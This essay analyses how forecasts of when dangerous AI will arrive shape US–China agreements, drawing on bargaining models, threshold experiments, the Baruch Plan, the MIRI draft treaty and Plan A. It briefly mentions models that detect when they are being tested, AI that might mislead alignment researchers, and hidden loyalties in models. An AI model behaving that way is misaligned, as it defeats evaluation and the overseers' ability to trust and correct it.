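Two governments negotiating over AI may share the same uncertainty about when a dangerous capability will arrive. Both might put F(t), the probability that it arrives by year t, at 10% for 2028 and 90% for 2050. Or they may disagree, with one fairly confident that the capability will arrive by 2028 and the other fairly confident that it won't.

Shared uncertainty can make an agreement easier or harder to reach, depending on what the governments are unsure about. Disagreement about dates usually makes an agreement harder to reach, but it can also allow a bargain that two governments with the same forecast would have no reason to make.

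### Not knowing who will benefit

People find it easier to agree on a fair rule when they can't tell whether it will help or hurt them. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan called this the veil of uncertainty and used it to explain how a society could agree on a constitution. A dairy farmer will fight a cut in milk subsidies, but might accept a general rule against government interference in any price, because its effect on the farm is much harder to predict. The effects of a rule are harder to predict when it covers more cases and lasts longer.

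The political scientist Oran Young brought the idea of a "veil of uncertainty" into the study of treaties in *The politics of international regime formation* (1989). In *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), Young distinguishes it from the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people don't know their position in society. Governments know their position but may be unable to predict how an institution will affect them over time.

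Countries can agree on equal terms more easily when they don't know who will win the race to advanced AI. If advanced AI is expected soon, the current American lead makes it easier to guess who will win. The forecasts that give countries the most reason to hurry therefore also make equal terms hardest to agree on.

Kolstad (2005), in *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements*, worked out the effect for two countries that share a pollution problem. Each country i gains θ_i from every unit of pollution that either of them cuts, with θ_i equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The cost of cutting rises with the square of the amount. If both countries have the same cost factor c, country A's gain from the jointly best plan, compared with each country acting alone, is

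(θ_A² − θ_B²/2) / c

Before either country learns its own θ, each expects it to be 0.5, so both expect to gain and will sign. Once they know, A loses from the plan if θ_B is more than about 1.4 times θ_A, because A would be working mainly for B's benefit. The formula implies a 71% chance that one of the two would refuse unless the other paid it. Such payments are politically difficult, so Kolstad concludes that countries should try to agree before they learn who will win.

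Other research is less encouraging. Kolstad cites the economist Richard Cooper, who studied a century of public health agreements and concluded that countries are unlikely to cooperate systematically as long as cooperation has a cost and its benefits are uncertain. Finus and Pintassilgo (2013) argue in *The role of uncertainty and learning for the success of international climate agreements* that the veil helps only in exceptional conditions.

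Uncertainty about who will win also helps bargaining only if the rules last. Under a treaty that a party can leave at a few months' notice, like the Council of Europe's AI convention, a government can sign while it is unsure and withdraw when it finds that it is winning.

### Not knowing how much is enough

Uncertainty is more harmful when it concerns how much the parties must do to avoid a disaster. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this with 40 groups of ten students in Magdeburg, Germany.

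Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip earned each member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Each student also had €20 they couldn't spend on chips, so nobody could end up in debt. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, knowing that neither was binding.

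In the first version, the students knew that the group needed 150 chips. In the other three, they were uncertain about the loss (€10 to €20), the number of chips needed (100 to 200), or both. A spinning wheel determined the uncertain values after the students had bought their chips.

| Version | Average target proposed | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss known | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
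| Threshold known, loss uncertain | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold uncertain, loss known | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Both failures with a known threshold happened because one student bought far fewer chips than promised. Of the 20 groups that faced an uncertain threshold, only four bought enough chips to have any chance of success. Their chance was at most 20%, and all four lost when the wheel was spun.

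The students' incentives explain the collapse. Suppose the group needs exactly 150 chips to avoid disaster and everyone else buys 15. A student who leaves out the five expensive ones saves €5 but loses €15.25. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip after the hundredth reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the student who buys the chip. The chip also earns the student €0.05, so an expensive chip returns €0.20 but costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group. All ten students would gain if everyone bought the expensive chips, but each student does better by not buying them.

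Students who didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets than those who did, but bought about half as many chips. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82% bought fewer than they had pledged. They treated targets and pledges mainly as a way to get others to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in climate diplomacy. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 set a limit of 2°C of warming, but the cuts countries pledged were almost certainly too small to meet it.

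They then asked how precise the students' knowledge had to be. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), they calculated that if everyone else does their share, a student has a reason to buy the last expensive chips only if

range of possible thresholds ≤ X / (c − b)

Here X is the €15 loss, c is the €1 price of a chip and b is the €0.05 each chip earns its buyer, so cooperation should fail once the range exceeds 15.8 chips. The experiment compared five ranges, all centred on 150, with ten groups of ten students for each.

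| Chips needed | Groups that bought enough to be certain of success | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

When the range was 145 to 155 chips, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of success. When it was 140 to 160, every group failed. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 did not help any group succeed, but narrowing it from 20 to 10 made a large difference. Better forecasts may likewise do little for cooperation until they become very good. Barrett and Dannenberg warn that early signs of a climate threshold may come too late to act on.

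### How far the experiments apply to dates

An unknown arrival date creates a similar problem. Suppose a capability is equally likely to arrive at any time within a window of W years, and one government's extra effort would bring an agreement into force a year sooner. The earlier start removes 1/W of the risk. If the government would lose X in a disaster and the effort costs it c, it has a reason to make the effort only if W is less than X/c. If the effort costs 5% of the loss, the window must be shorter than 20 years.

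The August forecasts for the Automated Coder fall on both sides of that line. Kokotajlo's 10% and 90% dates are a little over three years apart, while Lifland's are 43 years apart. The comparison is rough because neither forecaster spreads the probability evenly, but it shows how a very wide forecast can weaken each government's reason to act, even when all would gain from acting together.

Governments also have a disadvantage the students didn't, because forecasters disagree about the probabilities. In a similar experiment, groups did especially badly when they knew neither the threshold nor how likely each possible value was. Groups coped better if members shared the burden fairly and signalled early that they were willing to contribute.

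The analogy fails in several ways. The students could not change the threshold in the experiments, whereas slower development would delay the arrival date itself. The students bought chips only once, while governments can watch each other and adjust. With ten equal players, a chip was also worth ten times as much to the group as to its buyer. Between two countries the ratio would be only two, so each would have less reason to leave the work to the other.

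More importantly, no student could win anything by crossing the threshold first. A state in an AI race may expect to, so even a date that everyone knew might not bring cooperation. If all governments were certain that superintelligence would arrive in June 2029, they would know how long they had to reach an agreement, but they could also use that time to try to win the race. The students also knew that falling short would cost them money. Their uncertainty about whether they would lose €10, €20 or something in between made no difference to cooperation, but a dispute about whether there is any danger at all is very different.

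*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people cooperate more when the threshold for danger is uncertain than when there is no threshold. Warnings about AI without exact dates may therefore increase cooperation somewhat, though not necessarily enough.

Barrett and Dannenberg recommend giving countries a reason to join that doesn't depend on fear of the threshold. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members, so countries lost more than they gained by staying out. Macron's proposal to open markets only to companies that accept the Paris Call's principles could work similarly, since a company that refused would lose customers whether superintelligence came in 2028 or 2048.

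### When each government is sure of a different date

Suppose that in December 2026 one government, the believer, sees an 80% chance that a dangerous capability will arrive by the end of 2028. Another, the sceptic, sees a 20% chance. Each would lose 30 points if the capability arrived without limits. Limits would prevent that loss, but each government would lose 10 points by adopting them, for example through lost growth.

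If the limits start immediately, a government gains from them when

p × 30 > 10

where p is its own probability of arrival. The believer expects to gain 14 points and the sceptic to lose 4, so the sceptic refuses. They could agree completely about the danger and the cost and still fail to reach a deal because of the date.

They also value delay differently, which affects the terms. The believer thinks there is only a 45% chance that another year will pass without the capability, while the sceptic puts it at 89%. In a standard model of bargaining, two sides take turns making offers, and the one that loses less by waiting gets more. If offers follow each other quickly and the gains vanish when the capability arrives, the believer's share of the gains is

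r_S / (r_B + r_S)

Here r_B and r_S are the yearly rates at which the believer and the sceptic expect the opportunity to disappear. In this example they are 0.80 and 0.11, so the believer gets about 12% of the gains.

A government that privately expects advanced AI capabilities to arrive early has a reason to sound calmer than it is, and one that wants better terms has a reason to sound sceptical of early dates. Official statements about timing may therefore reveal more about a government's bargaining position than about its forecast.

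Governments that disagree about when advanced AI will arrive may both delay an agreement because each expects events to prove it right. The government that doubts the early date thinks the other will ask for less after a year without major advances. The government that expects early arrival thinks new results will change the sceptic's mind, but it can't safely wait long for them.

### Promises that apply only if the capability arrives

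The two governments can get around the disagreement by agreeing to limits that begin only if the capability arrives by the end of 2028. Each then pays the 10 points only in the case where the limits are worth 30, so the condition for signing becomes

p × (30 − 10) > 0

Any government that gives the capability some chance of arriving will sign, however small that chance. The sceptical government's expected loss falls from 10 points to 2, because it thinks it will probably never have to keep the promise.

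| Agreement | Believer's expected gain | Sceptic's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Limits start now | +14 | −4 |
| Limits start only if the capability arrives | +16 | +4 |
| The same, with an even chance that the limits come too late | +4 | +1 |

The disagreement can even create something to trade. Suppose the sceptic makes a promise that, if the capability arrives early, would lose it 10 points and gain the believer 10. The sceptic puts the chance of early arrival at 20% and expects to lose 2 points, while the believer puts it at 80% and expects to gain 8. The believer could offer a concession worth 5 points today, such as easier access to chips or testing technology, and both would expect to come out ahead. If both put the chance at 50%, the expected loss and gain would be equal, and there would be nothing to gain from the exchange. The promise has to come from the sceptic, because the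 believer would want at least 8 points for making the same promise, and the sceptic would value it at only 2.

The main weakness of conditional limits, shown in the last row of the table, is that they may come too late to contain the capability they wait for. If the chance of this is two-thirds or more, a promise of such limits is worth nothing to either side. The believer might then do better to pay the sceptic to accept limits immediately. A payment of 6 points would leave the believer with an expected gain of 8 and the sceptic with 2. Both would be better off than with conditional limits that have an even chance of being late.

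Even if an agreement's limits take effect only once a particular capability has been built, the parties would have to prepare inspections before they knew whether they would need them, because verification takes a long time to set up. They must also agree in advance on an observable event that triggers the limits, but the company that builds the capability may be the first to know and may have reason not to disclose it.

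The sceptical government may also be tempted to break its promise when the limits are due to take effect. It signed because it expected they would never apply, and if its own companies turn out to have the capability, it may prefer to keep that capability to itself. Kolstad recognises that agreements with obligations that depend on later events would largely remove bargaining problems, but thinks political realities make governments unlikely to pursue them.

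Conditional promises also can't settle a dispute about danger. If the sceptic expects to lose only 5 points when the capability arrives, limits that lose it 10 are a bad deal whenever they start. Trump seems to disagree with the AI companies more about danger than about timing, so such a promise might not interest him. But proposing one would help show what a government really objects to. If a government expects superintelligence after 2040 and still refuses limits that would apply only if it arrived before 2029, timing probably isn't the main objection.

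### Forecasts of the Soviet atomic bomb

American officials faced a similar disagreement after the Second World War, when they had to decide how much to offer for international control of atomic energy. The value of the American monopoly on the bomb depended on how long the Soviet Union would take to build its own.

Many scientists expected the American lead in atomic weapons to last only a few years. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime research, told the secretary of war that a technically advanced country could catch up in three or four years. The Franck Report, written by a group of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, warned in June 1945 that the Soviet Union could retrace the American work within a few years, even if the United States tried to keep it secret.

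General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, expected a much longer wait. At a public meeting in Washington in December 1945, he said the bomb was a problem for Americans' grandchildren. When someone objected that the project's scientists almost unanimously disagreed, Groves replied that they didn't understand the problem. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010) collects his and several other forecasts:

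| Forecaster | Expected Soviet bomb | Years after the actual test in 1949 |
|---|---|---|
| Groves, testifying to Congress | In 20 years (about 1965) | About 16 |
| Many specialists on the Soviet Union, 1948 | In five to ten years (1953–58) | 4 to 9 |
| US Joint Chiefs of Staff | Mid- to late 1950s | About 6 to 10 |
| An engineer in *Look* magazine, 1948 | 1954 | 5 |
| Many scientists | 1952 | 3 |

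Some scientists thought it would take until 1970. Of the American institutions, only the Air Force got the date right.

Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts that over three months in 1945, Leslie Groves gave three different ranges for how long the Soviet Union would take to build an atomic bomb, and hedged each of them. In September he told the War Department it would take ten years, three of them for the science. He was the only person with access to information about every part of the problem, from the physics to the supply of materials.

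That knowledge may have misled Groves, because he judged the Soviet task by how hard it had been for American industry. According to War on the Rocks, industrialists who had worked on the project strengthened his confidence. One of them, Rafferty, estimated that the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a plant like the one that enriched American uranium, and five just to develop the porous barrier inside it. In a 1948 magazine article, Groves wrote that they couldn't build a bomb within a decade even if they had received complete blueprints at the end of the war.

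The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. The bomb used plutonium from a reactor, so the Soviets didn't have to finish an enrichment plant first. They had obtained the design of the Nagasaki bomb from spies and had found uranium in Central Europe that Groves hadn't expected them to have.

American intelligence agencies made a smaller mistake than Groves. In October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. According to a history published by the CIA, they warned that a ten-year estimate "cannot be based on evidence" and had to be projected from known facts. In the summer of 1949 they still considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most likely, so the test came before they thought it possible. According to a review roundtable in the Texas National Security Review, the error came from excluding trained scientists from intelligence work after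 the war and from policymakers' reliance on people like Groves.

### The Baruch Plan

The first American proposal for international control assumed that the American monopoly on atomic bombs would be short. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who headed a federal power company, led the work on the proposal, which appeared in March 1946. It called for an international authority that would own or control uranium mines and every plant capable of producing material for bombs. Countries could run only the less dangerous activities themselves. If one seized a plant, the others would have time to respond before it could build weapons.

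The changeover would happen in stages. The authority would first survey and take control of raw materials, and the United States would gradually hand over its knowledge and plants. The United States could keep making bombs until a later stage, for which the report set no date.

President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American position to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority but added guaranteed punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, then arrange controls.

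Ten of the 12 members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan at the end of December, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan needed Soviet consent, so it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb a little over three years after Baruch's speech.

Washington had much less reason to compromise under Groves's forecast than under Bush and Conant's. If Groves was right, about 19 years of the monopoly remained when Baruch spoke, and a few years of hard bargaining would use up little of it. If Bush and Conant were right, the United States would lose the monopoly in one to two years anyway, so it had less to lose by offering more. Groves directly influenced the proposal, since he sat on Acheson's committee and later advised Baruch.

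The historian Gregg Herken argues in *The Winning Weapon* (1980) that American leaders put too much faith in their atomic monopoly, partly because Groves believed that the United States and Britain controlled most of the world's good uranium. That faith plausibly made them less willing to change the order of the stages or give way on the veto.

But the long forecast probably affected the American terms more than the outcome. The Acheson–Lilienthal report predicted a short monopoly and would still have let the United States keep its bombs during the first stages of its plan. Truman's advisers knew about the scientists' estimates, and by October 1946 their own intelligence agencies expected a Soviet bomb within four to seven years. Congress was also unwilling to share atomic knowledge. That summer it passed a law that cut off even Britain, which had helped build the bomb.

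The Soviet leadership had strong reasons to refuse the American plan. Joseph Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. It would have opened Soviet mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had its weapons. Neither side trusted the other. Canada had exposed a Soviet spy ring in February 1946, and the United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific during the talks. A more accurate American forecast might have produced a better offer, but Stalin would probably have rejected any plan that stopped him from building a bomb.

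An early date also made an agreement less attractive to the side that expected to gain the capability. The sooner Stalin thought he would have a bomb, the less reason he had to accept a freeze that left only the Americans with one. China could reason the same way about AI if it expected to close the gap within a year or two. An American official who judges China's progress by its small supply of advanced chips could repeat Groves's mistake if Chinese companies find a way to gain the capability with fewer.

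A conditional promise would have been hard to design in 1946. Someone who believed Groves's forecast would have seen little risk in promising that the United States would give up its own bombs if the Soviet Union built one before 1950. But that promise would have given Stalin another reason to hurry.

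## Agreements that set limits in advance

Some researchers want states to restrict AI before anyone can prove that the next models would be dangerous, because conditional limits may start too late. They accept that some of these restrictions may turn out to be unnecessary.

### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete treaty text with commentary. Its authors, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify stopping. The halt they propose would last until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

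The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first executive council, where each would have a veto. A technical body would run the agreement day to day. Members would sell AI chips only to each other, which would give other countries a reason to join.

The central rules limit the computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a chip performs:

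| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Developers report code and data beforehand, use only approved methods and need written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| Over 10^23 FLOP of further training for a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

The ban would start at a level of training compute that many existing models already exceed. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP.

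To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, they would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models. Inspectors would watch through cameras, measure power use and rerun samples of declared work to check that nobody was secretly training a new model. They would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced ones.

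The draft also prohibits research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. Whistleblowers could claim asylum. A country that tried to build superintelligence anyway would face sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres.

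The verification has a gap because a surprise inspection needs the consent of the whole executive council. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections of sites on their own soil. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to also rely heavily on their own intelligence services.

### What the draft assumes about the future

The treaty text gives no date for the arrival of superintelligence, though several of its clauses depend on forecasts. It requires states to avoid anything that materially advances AI towards superintelligence, on the grounds that nobody knows when further progress would produce it.

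Scher and colleagues chose the 10^24 limit on the assumption that models trained with less computation, using 2025 methods, will not be dangerous. They would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They call their numbers best guesses and set them low to leave a margin for error.

The limits were also designed to be easy to adjust. The technical body would test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to see whether small models were becoming more capable. If they were, the body's director could lower the limits at once. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it.

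The draft also relies on an outdated assumption about existing models. It restricts training much more tightly than the use of these models because, in August 2025, they did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warned that once AI could substantially automate AI research, governments would also have to control its use, which would require more invasive measures. A year later, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development. If states adopted the draft unchanged in December 2026, companies could keep running models that already do much of the work the treaty prohibits people from doing. Inspectors would have to distinguish an AI improving training methods from one writing ordinary software, and Scher and colleagues don't know how hard that would be.

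### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less computation. If the computation needed falls by a factor of k each year, a threshold that starts at T0 must fall to

T(t) = T0 / k^t

after t years to keep the same capability out of reach. Scher and colleagues take k to be 3, from a 2024 study of language models. That is an average over past years, and the present rate may be different.

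The table starts from the draft's 10^24 FLOP and sets k to 3. It also shows how long the largest unmonitored cluster, 16 H100s, would take to train a model of that capability. Training takes two years at the start, and the table shows how small the cluster would have to be to keep it at two years.

| Years elapsed | Computation needed for the same capability | Training time on 16 H100s | Cluster that would need two years |
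|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days | 0.2 |

By the third year, inspectors would have to track individual chips. After 4.2 years, a developer could reach the originally prohibited capability with 10^22 FLOP, the threshold below which the draft requires no oversight.

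The time the fall to 10^22 takes depends heavily on k. With a k of 2, it takes 6.6 years. If algorithms everywhere improved at twice the old pace, in line with METR's estimate for Anthropic, k would be 9 and the fall would take 2.1 years. A k of 9 is probably too pessimistic, since the estimate covers one company and doesn't isolate the effect of algorithms.

The threshold has also become weaker since it was proposed. If training efficiency triples each year (k = 3), 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 can train a model that would have taken 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP in August 2025. That is enough for a model like DeepSeek-R1, which the limit would originally have ruled out. To have the same effect now, the limit would have to be 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP. If negotiators then needed five years to make the treaty work, the estimate derived from Guest's research, the limit would have to be about 10^21 FLOP, which sixteen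 H100s could perform in about 17 hours.

This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as computation. If the restrictions cut k to 1.3, the fall from 10^24 to 10^22 would take more than 17 years. They acknowledge that limiting research is normally a bad idea but think a cap on computation can't last without such limits. Sudden advances would remain a problem because they come without the warning that a steady decline gives. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 in one step, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

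Lowering the limits every year would also be a political problem. Each reduction would need American and Chinese approval within 30 days, so a government that had come to regret the treaty could weaken it by withholding approval.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. The deal, called Plan A, would let AI keep improving under joint supervision. The six authors present it as a year-by-year scenario, partly because writing out the details exposes weaknesses that a list of policies can hide. They don't predict that governments will make the deal.

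In Plan A's scenario, the two countries reach their agreement in 2029. Without it, companies would fully automate AI research and build superintelligence in 2030. In the early 2030s, both governments raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. In the middle of the decade, they hold it at about the level of the best human experts and spend several years using systems at that level to work on alignment. Plan A reserves "superintelligence" for systems well beyond this level, but by the more common definition, the pause comes at or just past the threshold for superintelligence.

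The deal is set in 2029 because of the assumed arrival in 2030 and American politics. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* says the authors expect AI to dominate the 2028 presidential election and the new administration to act afterward. But Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) on the 80,000 Hours podcast in July that his median forecast for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. On that forecast, a deal in 2029 is more likely than not to come after the event it is supposed to prevent. In November the group's forecasters moved their forecast for a similar milestone to 2027. The authors do say they want something like Plan A soon, because they don't know how much time is left.

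Under Plan A, companies would also publish how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters, but customers' conversations would stay private. Outsiders could then judge whether a company was taking risks or building hidden loyalties into its models. Dozens of companies in several countries could catch up with the leaders, so no small group would control the most powerful AI.

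Plan A predicts that computing power will keep growing under the deal, which would make the deal's collapse dangerous. Kokotajlo thinks a resumed race might use ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before, and would move much faster. Plan A proposes that the parties respond to a collapse by destroying the data centres built since the deal, returning everyone to roughly where they began. A government that had left the deal would have strong reason to protect its newest data centres, so the others would need a credible way to disable them.

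### What Plan A assumes about verification

In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains how the two governments would check on each other. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records and power use, and move nearly all of them into data centres open to the other side's auditors. The authors estimate that this would account for 98.5% of chips. Monitoring devices for the data centres would take one to two years to develop. Kokotajlo estimates that the first equipment would cost under $10 billion, and that the later cost would be 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre.

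On that schedule, engineers would have to start work on the devices by 2027 or 2028 for a deal in 2029. If the deal had to come in 2027 instead, devices that take a year would barely be ready, and devices that take two years would be late.

The missing 1.5% of chips is the harder problem. Plan A calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion that gave its owner a decisive advantage. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year (k = 3), the hidden chips could do after 3.8 years what the entire stock could do at the start. For the hidden chips to need ten years to reach that level, k would have to stay below about 1.5. This rough check doesn't refute Plan A's figure, because matching the original stock is easier than winning a decisive advantage. But it does suggest that the deal would have to slow the improvement of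 algorithms considerably, which Plan A also aims to do.

Publishing research seems to work against that aim, because the secret project could read everything. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that published discoveries, such as Google's transformer, have driven most of AI's progress, and that governments should punish researchers for spreading new ones. One of the authors replied that such a ban would make it harder for the public to assess the risks and the companies' safety claims. Another commenter pointed out that if only Washington and Beijing knew an extremely efficient method, each could use it without the other finding out. Another disadvantage of publication, raised in a discussion of *AI 2040* on the Alignment Forum, is that governments can't reverse it if it turns out to be a mistake.

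MIRI's draft is therefore meant to prevent certain discoveries, while Plan A is meant to make sure that everyone sees them. In the same comments, an employee of Lightcone, which helped with the scenario, proposed a third approach of heavily restricting the supply of chips and letting research continue more slowly. The commenter thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. If most improvements in algorithms depend on large experiments, as another participant believed, fewer chips would also lower k.

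### Objections and replies

The most technical objection is that the limits are arbitrary. Scher and colleagues reply that treaties often use exact numbers because vague standards cause disputes. The 1974 treaty on underground nuclear tests set a limit of 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required its members to scrap dozens of large warships. These examples show that governments can agree on a number and check it, but they are weaker evidence that 10^24 FLOP is a useful limit. Kilotons measure destructive power directly, whereas FLOP measure only how much calculation went into a model, and the capability that a given amount of calculation produces changes every year. Plan A's ceiling on capabilities is closer to the danger itself, but it needs reliable tests, and some models can now detect when they are being tested.

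Both designs would let foreign inspectors into some of the most valuable buildings in the world, where they might learn commercial and military secrets. MIRI's draft allows more automated checks at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues point out that US nuclear plants already have two resident government inspectors each, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras. They respond to critics who fear authoritarian government by arguing that, without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence.

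The nuclear precedents support inspecting data centres better than they support policing ideas. In 1946 the United States made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private citizens worked it out for themselves. The government dropped the best-known test case in 1979, before the Supreme Court could decide whether the secrecy rule violated freedom of speech. A ban on AI research would affect a much larger field, in which a few people with ordinary computers might make an important discovery.

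Scher and colleagues accept the objection about lack of political will more readily than any other. They wrote that as of mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to stop. They therefore describe a gradual route that starts with joint declarations and secure communication channels, then adds confidential disclosures about data centres and powerful systems, and ends with limits. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 resembles an early step on this route. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the two governments to also use their AI dialogue to prepare verification measures.

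According to Rodriguez and Cox, even the Plan A team gives the plan, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening. If it did happen, Kokotajlo still sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He defends recommending it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

The two groups disagree about what would happen during a slowdown. Nate Soares of MIRI called the scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but he doubts that the plan would work as written. He expects people who rely on AI for alignment research to settle on wrong answers and continue. He finds a full shutdown more promising and hopes that attempting Plan A might produce enough evidence to persuade leaders to choose one. Alexander, a co-author of Plan A, worries that a shutdown would not last. He cites the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely survived two years, and New START, the last treaty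 limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which expired in 2026.

### The cost if powerful AI is near or far

The strongest reason to oppose advance limits is doubt about the forecast that superintelligence will come soon. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who doubts it, finds Plan A so implausible that he struggles to say where to begin. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* defends the forecast but accepts that anyone who shares Lee's doubt should oppose the plan.

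Alexander was more dismissive of this possibility, writing that none of the argument really matters if AI produces only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s. Readers of Astral Codex Ten objected that a slowdown would then delay those innovations for no benefit. They are right, at least about policies that would actually slow AI development.

The size of that loss depends on the agreement's design. A 20-year halt loses about 20 years of progress whether superintelligence is two years away or 15. Under Plan A's ceiling, the loss is much smaller if progress is slow. If superintelligence would not have arrived before the end of 2041, a promise to wait until 2040 delays nothing, and companies might never reach the ceiling while it applied.

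A simple example shows how much the delay could reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose superintelligence built today would carry a 20% risk, each year of safety research before it arrives removes a tenth of the remaining risk, and governments sign in time. Scher and colleagues set no fixed length for their halt, so the table uses 20 years.

| Design | Superintelligence without a deal | Delay | Risk without a deal | Risk with a deal | Risk removed per year of delay |
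|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI halt | In 2 years | 20 years | 16.2% | 2.0% | 0.7 points |
| MIRI halt | In 15 years | 20 years | 4.1% | 0.5% | 0.2 points |
| Plan A | In 2 years | 12 years | 16.2% | 4.6% | 1.0 points |
| Plan A | In 15 years | None | 4.1% | 4.1% | Not applicable |

Someone who thinks a year without better AI is as bad as adding 0.4 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe would accept the halt under the two-year forecast and reject it under the 15-year one. The percentages are invented, and the example leaves out a good deal. If expert-level AI speeds up safety research, as Plan A intends, the plan would reduce the risk more than the table shows. It would reduce the risk less if Soares is right that the AI would mislead people.

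People would still get some benefits from AI during a halt. MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing models and makes exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars. Kokotajlo thinks that AI frozen at its July 2026 level would still, over about 20 years, change society as much as the internet did. But under any forecast, a halt would hurt patients whose diseases can't be cured without the help of a more capable general-purpose model.

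Plan A would have drawbacks under the 15-year forecast too. American companies would give up their research secrets and so have less reason to invest in research. Any measures that slowed the improvement of algorithms would take effect even if the ceiling didn't. Auditors would still have to watch the data centres, although this would be a minor expense for the industry at the costs Kokotajlo gives.

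Under the two-year forecast, the bigger worry is that neither agreement would be ready in time. A deal in 2029 would come too late, and MIRI's draft allows 120 days after it enters into force just to collect the chips. Kokotajlo now favours starting with American law and inviting China to match it, since he thinks Chinese developers build largely on American progress and would slow down too. Among other things, he suggests requiring companies to limit research to 20% of their computing power and reserve the rest for customers. Congress could pass such a rule without waiting for a treaty and repeal it if superintelligence turned out to be far away.

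## Agreements that respond to events

Governments can agree on limits without sharing a forecast if the limits start, change and end in response to events that all of them can observe. Such an agreement puts little burden on its parties if AI progresses slowly. If AI progresses quickly, the protection it offers depends on how early the parties notice these events and how fast they can act.

### How limits start

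An if-then commitment is a promise to put particular safeguards in place if an AI model gains a certain capability, and to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea with METR in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He has since joined Anthropic to work on its if-then policy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*.

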